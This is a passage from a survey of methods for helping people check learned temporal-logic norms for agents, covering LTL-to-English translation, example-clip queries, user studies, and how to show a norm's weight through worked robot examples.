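Recent tests of language models mostly cover the opposite direction, translating English into LTL. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) examines how well off-the-shelf models translate written requirements and how consistently they produce the same formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) provides a benchmark that also covers grounding, the matching of phrases in a sentence to propositions. Accuracy on these tasks does not show that a model can explain a learned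 formula correctly.

The 2026 study also considers how people without training in logic could check a translation. The models briefly explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents, and the study discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. An explanation from the model that made the translation may repeat the model's mistake. A timeline produced directly from the formula avoids that risk, but the reader still has to interpret it correctly.

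A program could translate a learned norm's English sentence back into LTL and test whether the result is equivalent to the original formula. This would catch many translation errors but not misunderstandings by the reader. For example, "The robot stays outside until a nurse gives permission" translates back correctly into "not inside U permission", but many readers would not realize that the formula requires permission to be given eventually. "A nurse gives permission at some point, and the robot stays outside until then" is clearer.

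### Showing what the agent may do

People can also learn about a rule from examples of behavior. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search for video clips of an agent. A user fills in a template with a starting situation, a final situation and a condition on what happens in between. The system turns these into a temporal logic formula and finds clips that satisfy it. For instance, a user can ask for clips in which a car moves from lane 1 to lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout.

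Amitai and colleagues tested the templates with 40 people recruited online, who had about ten minutes of training. Participants matched queries with clips or descriptions, choosing from four options each time. About 90% of them answered correctly on four of the six questions. This is much better than the results for full formulas, but the task was easier because participants didn't have to consider everything a rule might allow.

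About 90% of the wrong answers came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on what happens between the start and the end. The second mistake is more worrying for norms, because rules about how to reach a goal are conditions of this kind. In another study, participants with some knowledge of AI used the system to look for faults in an agent, and they did better than participants who watched a fixed selection of clips.

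The choice of examples matters when people check a learned norm. A clip of the agent visiting red, green and blue in that order fits both the true rule and ILCL's formula, so it cannot reveal the difference between them. A clip of the agent going from blue to green to red can reveal it, if the system labels that run "allowed". Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such borderline cases automatically by looking for behaviors that only just satisfy a rule. The queries that Roy and Huang use to choose between formulas could serve the same purpose, since each is a sequence that one formula accepts and another rejects.

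Siu and colleagues recommend showing people several rules and asking which one is right, because people tend to approve a rule when it is the only one they see. Kasenberg and Scheutz's method already returns several alternative formulas. An interface could show "always clean" and "always eventually clean" side by side, with an example of a robot that waits a week before it starts vacuuming. The user would only have to decide whether that delay is acceptable.

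*Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), which studies another formal language, also suggests that people convey rules better by demonstrating them than by writing formulas. Participants expressed rules for arranging objects in both ways, and the researchers compared the results with the 12 formulas underlying a set of example arrangements. Rules inferred from the demonstrations scored between 0.74 and 1 on every formula. The rules that participants wrote in the formal language scored 0.8 or more on three formulas and 0.2 or less on the other nine. Participants also tended to disagree that their written rules captured what they meant.

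When a method learns a reward as well as a norm, examples could also make the weight easier to understand. Suppose the hospital rule has a weight of 0.4. Entering without permission has a violation cost of 9, so it is worth 10 − 0.4 × 9 = 6.4 to the robot. Waiting four steps for permission is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6, so the robot waits. Waiting five steps is worth about 5.9, so it enters without permission. A person who saw both cases would know how much delay the robot accepts before it breaks the rule, and could object if that was too little. None of these studies tested whether people can use examples this way.
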